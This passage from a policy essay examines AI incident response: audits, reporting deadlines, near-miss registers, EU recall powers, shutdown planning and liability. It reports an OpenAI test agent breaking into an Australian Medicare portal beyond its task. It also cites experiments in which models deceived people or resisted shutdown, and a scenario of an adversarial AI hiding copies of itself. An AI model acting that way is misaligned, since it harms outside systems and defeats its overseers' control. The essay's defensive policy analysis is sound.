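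The Act also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The July breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably count only under a provision on models that deceive their developer, and only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An auditor could therefore approve a response plan that doesn't cover breaches of that kind.

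The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act bars payments that depend on the result and forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

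Auditors in Illinois will see unredacted versions of what developers publish, but the public will get a summary and a redacted report. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a failed backup could help an attacker. A developer could still safely publish how long recovery took in a drill and how many earlier findings were still unresolved.

It is unclear who will carry out these audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The shortage of auditors may be less severe for recovery, since restoring a backup or timing a handover requires less specialised knowledge than testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

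California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence. CIO Dive mentions no recovery requirement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyses an early version of the bill, which set minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws. If the final law works the same way, whether an auditor tests recovery will depend on the law that requires the audit. BillTrack50 reports that the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it.

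The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

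Under the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The internal team and the board committee have to ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not require the external auditor to confirm the repairs or test whether customers' services could be restored.

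| | Status | Is an audit compulsory? | Does it cover recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, every year for large developers | Partly: auditors check compliance with the developer's own incident-response plan |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | CIO Dive reports no new duty | CIO Dive reports no recovery requirement |
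| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No, the companies volunteered | Partly: detection and fixing problems, but not restoring services |

Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies plan to develop standards together, which could let them choose criteria they already meet. On 26 October, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) still described the accord as a voluntary, one-page document. In November, Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

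Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. California's register may eventually do part of this job, since the bill included a way to report misconduct by auditors. Such a body could check audits of recovery by repeating a few of the drills and comparing the times.

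## Laws, duties and powers for responding to AI incidents

An audit can show whether a company could recover from a failure in its own systems. But if its AI breaks into another organisation's systems, the people who run them may not know that anything needs repair until somebody tells them. A government may also need legal power to stop the AI and a way to work with other countries, and somebody has to pay for the damage.

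### The breach of the Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research Australian medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

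The break-in happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. That was 84 days after the break-in, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to its discovery by OpenAI | 54 |
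| From discovery to OpenAI's email | 30 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

More than half of the delay came before anyone knew of the breach. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of old agent runs, and the government's monitoring missed it. OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*).

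OpenAI then wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The Australian National Audit Office had earlier audited how the agency managed cyber incidents, and the agency had agreed to ten recommendations. In the same audit, 82 per cent of the government bodies surveyed said they had an incident response plan.

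### When developers have to report

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the deadlines for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the code's reporting schedule, and the law firm BCLP gives the deadline for cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

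| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
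| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

All these periods start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A 72-hour limit would have brought OpenAI's notice forward from 10 September to 14 August, and a 15-day limit to 26 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, so a legal deadline needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

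The Medicare breach might not have required a report under any of these rules, so the definitions matter more here than the deadlines. California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophe. The EU code also covers serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Medicare case best, though OpenAI could have argued that this breach was not serious.

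A report under these laws also goes to a regulator, who would then have to pass the warning on. Services Australia needed to hear from OpenAI directly, because the flaw in its portal stayed open until someone there knew about it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is typical, even a three-day deadline is too long to protect other potential victims.

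A company that must report within hours will sometimes be wrong about what happened. The EU rules therefore let developers send an incomplete report first. Under the code, they then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A similar rule could require a company to send the victim a brief warning within a day and explain the incident later.

Australia is now writing its own rules. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, though it did not publish the review's findings. The recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" making it mandatory and time-bound, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government went further in its announcement, with plans for a new regulator, a required method of notification, and perhaps a criminal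 offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

HeadTopics also reports that the agent broke no current law. No court has ruled on this, and Australia prohibits computer intrusion. The police said they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Near misses

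The Medicare breach did little damage, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it as minor. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) would probably class it as a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The paper counts near misses as incidents, but notes that "AI incident" still had no agreed definition in July 2025.

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near misses and other dangerous situations from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names and publishes lessons from the reports. The US aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

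Near misses are useful because they are far more common than accidents. Suppose ten AI developers each have five near misses of the same kind a year, and one such event in 100 causes serious harm. Serious harm would then occur about once every two years. By then, a shared register would on average have received around 100 reports, while each developer would have seen only about ten events. If the register accepted only serious incidents, investigators would have no reports to study until the harm occurred.

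AI does not appear to have a full system for reporting near misses. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems (2025) says that the EU AI Act creates no duty to report incidents that are not serious. Under the code of practice, developers include relevant near-miss data when they report a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a near miss alone does not trigger a report. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press, which rarely hears of harmless events inside companies.

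Aviation's protection for the person who reports is harder to copy in AI, because a pilot's mistake is usually an individual's, while an AI incident may reveal a weakness in a company's main product. OpenAI searched for past breaches voluntarily, but a company has a reason not to search if it can be punished for what it finds and not for failing to look. Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report on time, but a new criminal offence could discourage reporting. Lawmakers could limit the protection to harm that a company discovers and reports itself, and withdraw it if the company later ignores the same weakness.

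Reports in aviation are also useful because thousands of people fly the same types of aircraft for decades. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so reports about a particular model's behaviour would quickly lose their value. Reports about weak sandboxes, unread alerts or excessive permissions would stay useful for longer.

### Article 15 and the power to withdraw a model

Reporting a dangerous system to a regulator achieves little if the regulator cannot act. The EU AI Act gives authorities some powers to intervene and sets standards that a system must meet beforehand.

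Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside or around the system. Backup and fail-safe plans count as ways to achieve robustness. The systems must also have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks.

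The article therefore puts robustness and much of resilience into a single duty. This helps a provider who builds a good fallback, since the law recognises it. But the article sets no recovery time and does not specify how a provider should divide its effort between the two. A provider could spend nearly all of its effort on making a model resist attacks and argue that this was appropriate. Technical standards could close the gap by requiring, for example, that providers be able to restore an earlier version of a hiring system within a day.

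Article 15 also covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its application. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk duties.

The European Commission has more immediate powers over general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it require a developer to fix a breach of the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcement, including recalls. There appears to be no public case so far of the Commission ordering a recall.

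A recall works well on a model that the developer hosts, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It also does little about an internal system that was never on the market, such as the agent in the Medicare case or the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The code of practice partly addresses this problem, since its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" (text reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). But a regulator who learns of an internal incident still needs clear authority to halt the test or training run.

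Speed is another difficulty. Evaluating a model and consulting its developer may take weeks, while an escaped agent can do its damage over a weekend. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that a government can act faster on a single hosted model, but also that a broad order can cut off customers around the world.

### Planning for loss of control

Some incidents might be too large for one regulator. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. Nothing on this scale has happened, but Gruetzemacher argues for planning anyway because recent experiments have found models that deceive people or resist being shut down, and because most research is about preventing such incidents rather than responding to them.

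He distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones. In an accidental incident, people lose control even though no system is working against them, for example because many agents react to one another faster than people can follow. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges use to halt trading in a crash and nuclear plants use to shut down a reactor. For adversarial incidents he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise each harsher step and keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

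The severity of the response comes in three classes:

| Class | Against an adversarial AI | After an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic cut-offs, human approval |
| 1 | Shutting down networks or denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

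Shutting an AI system out of the network would not be enough to end an incident. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, and that these could restart when officials restored the connection. Officials would have to remove the threat before easing the restrictions, which would do more harm the longer they lasted.

#### Whether society can bear a shutdown

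The most useful part of Gruetzemacher's proposal is to have governments strengthen food supplies, medical supply chains and backup power in advance, so that people can survive a shutdown. Cutting power could kill people who depend on medical equipment, and losing digital networks for days could interrupt supplies of food and medicine. Leaders who expect such consequences may refuse to order a shutdown even when they need one.

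A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability that an emergency is real, H the harm that a shutdown would then prevent, and C the harm that the shutdown causes. Judged by expected harm alone, a shutdown is worthwhile if:

p × H > C, so p > C/H

If H is 1,000 and C is 200, leaders should act only when they are more than 20 per cent sure. If better preparation cuts C to 50, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, so they can act earlier, while the evidence is still incomplete. The preparation also limits the damage from a false alarm.

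Gruetzemacher also suggests setting the threshold for each class by comparing the damage an incident has done with the damage the response would do. Applied literally, this would often mean waiting too long. If an incident has done 1 unit of damage, that damage doubles every day, and stopping it requires a shutdown that does 64 units of damage, then shutting down immediately limits the combined damage to 65 units. Waiting until the incident has done 64 units takes six days and brings the combined damage to 128. The damage from the response should be compared with the damage the incident would still do, as he does when discussing the most drastic shutdowns.

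Automatic mechanisms can cause false alarms. Suppose a national circuit-breaker trips wrongly on one day in 1,000 and a real emergency occurs once a century. It would cause about 36 unnecessary shutdowns for each necessary one. Gruetzemacher accepts that circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe class. His rule that a compromised circuit-breaker should default to disconnection also means that an attacker could cause a blackout just by tampering with it.

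Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan leaves out detection, verification and most of international coordination. These gaps are serious because officials would have to know whether they faced an accident or an adversary before choosing a response, and in July 2026 Hugging Face could not even tell whose agents had attacked it. He also calls resilience politically tractable, but notes that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Resilience is probably more tractable than a pause in AI development, and it would also be useful in wars and natural disasters, but it would need large budgets to prepare for an event that may never happen.

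### Exercises and international channels

Governments have rehearsed smaller incidents. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises in which AI companies and other participants talked through an imagined security incident, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information. The British financial exercise of October 2026 tested a worldwide cloud outage. None of these exercises tested shutting down essential infrastructure to stop an AI system. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, reports closed discussions in 2025 about what institutions serious AI incidents would require, so planning for those institutions is at an early stage.

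Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. A channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. To do this, each side needs officials who answer at any hour, agreement on what to report, and enough technical evidence to make a denial believable. OpenAI's warning to Australia went unread for a day and a half, even though it was sent to a working address. Regular test messages would reveal that kind of fault before an emergency.

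### The risk of abuse

A government with the power to stop a dangerous AI system can also use that power to stop a company it dislikes or prevent citizens from communicating. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days in 2011, during mass protests. No AI was involved, but a law that let officials shut down networks based on secret evidence about a rogue AI would make a similar shutdown easier to justify.

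Better preparation makes this danger worse in one respect, because a government has less reason to avoid a needless shutdown if shutdowns do less harm. Gruetzemacher recognises part of the problem. He says that a recovery that concentrated power would be inadequate, but he does not explain who would prevent it.

The power to shut down AI systems becomes more dangerous as its reach grows, so broader powers should have stricter limits. An official might be allowed to halt one model at one developer for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, because the order is easy to reverse and leaves few people without an alternative. An order to shut down a national network should require agreement from more than one institution and lapse quickly unless a court or parliament renews it. Judges could examine secret evidence at the time, and the government could publish its reasons later. Compensation for needless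 shutdowns would give officials another reason to be careful.

These checks take time, which a fast incident might not allow. The best answer is to settle as much as possible in advance, including who decides, what evidence they need and which essential services stay connected. Officials then have less to improvise in an emergency, when courts and legislators find it hardest to refuse them.

### Who pays for the damage

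Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can encourage care before an incident and fund recovery after it. It works best when victims can show who caused the harm and the responsible company can afford to pay. Incident reports and reliable logs can help victims show who was responsible. But companies may hesitate to report incidents if their reports can be used against them in court, so laws need to limit that use without hiding the facts the reports describe.

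The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage and loss of private data without proving that the producer was careless, though they must still show a defect. A bank or public agency cannot use the directive to recover its own losses. It would have to rely on contracts or national law, but the victim of a runaway agent may have no contract with the agent's developer.

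Even perfect liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm when the harm exceeds what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The public's expected loss is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $200 million. A precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would cut the public's expected loss by $1 billion but the developer's by only $100 million, so a developer guided by profit would not take it.

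Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer had to insure the full $200 billion at a fair price, the precaution would cut its premium by $1 billion a year and easily pay for itself. However, the insurer would need to observe the precaution, or the premium would be the same with or without it. The insurer would also need $200 billion to cover the loss. Jackson cites plausible AI incidents that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Ordinary insurance can handle much of that range, but not a $200 billion loss.

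American nuclear accident insurance could be a model for AI. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle costs above that. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But careless developers could pass some of their costs to careful ones unless contributions depended on audits and past incidents.

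A pool can also pay quickly. A lawsuit may take years, but a hospital that has lost its computers needs money for temporary staff within days. A public fund could pay the hospital first and then reclaim the money from the developer, so the developer would still have a reason to be careful. If the fund absorbed the loss, the hospital would recover just as quickly, but the developer would lose that incentive.

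Some losses would be too large for any such arrangement to cover. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $12.5 trillion through 2024. A developer worth $1 trillion could cover only 8 per cent of a similar loss by giving up everything it owned, and it would probably be worth far less after causing a pandemic. Governments would have to pay for most of the recovery, and no payment could compensate the people who died. For harm on that scale, the law has to require precautions before a developer trains or releases a model, because the threat of paying afterwards is too weak a deterrent.
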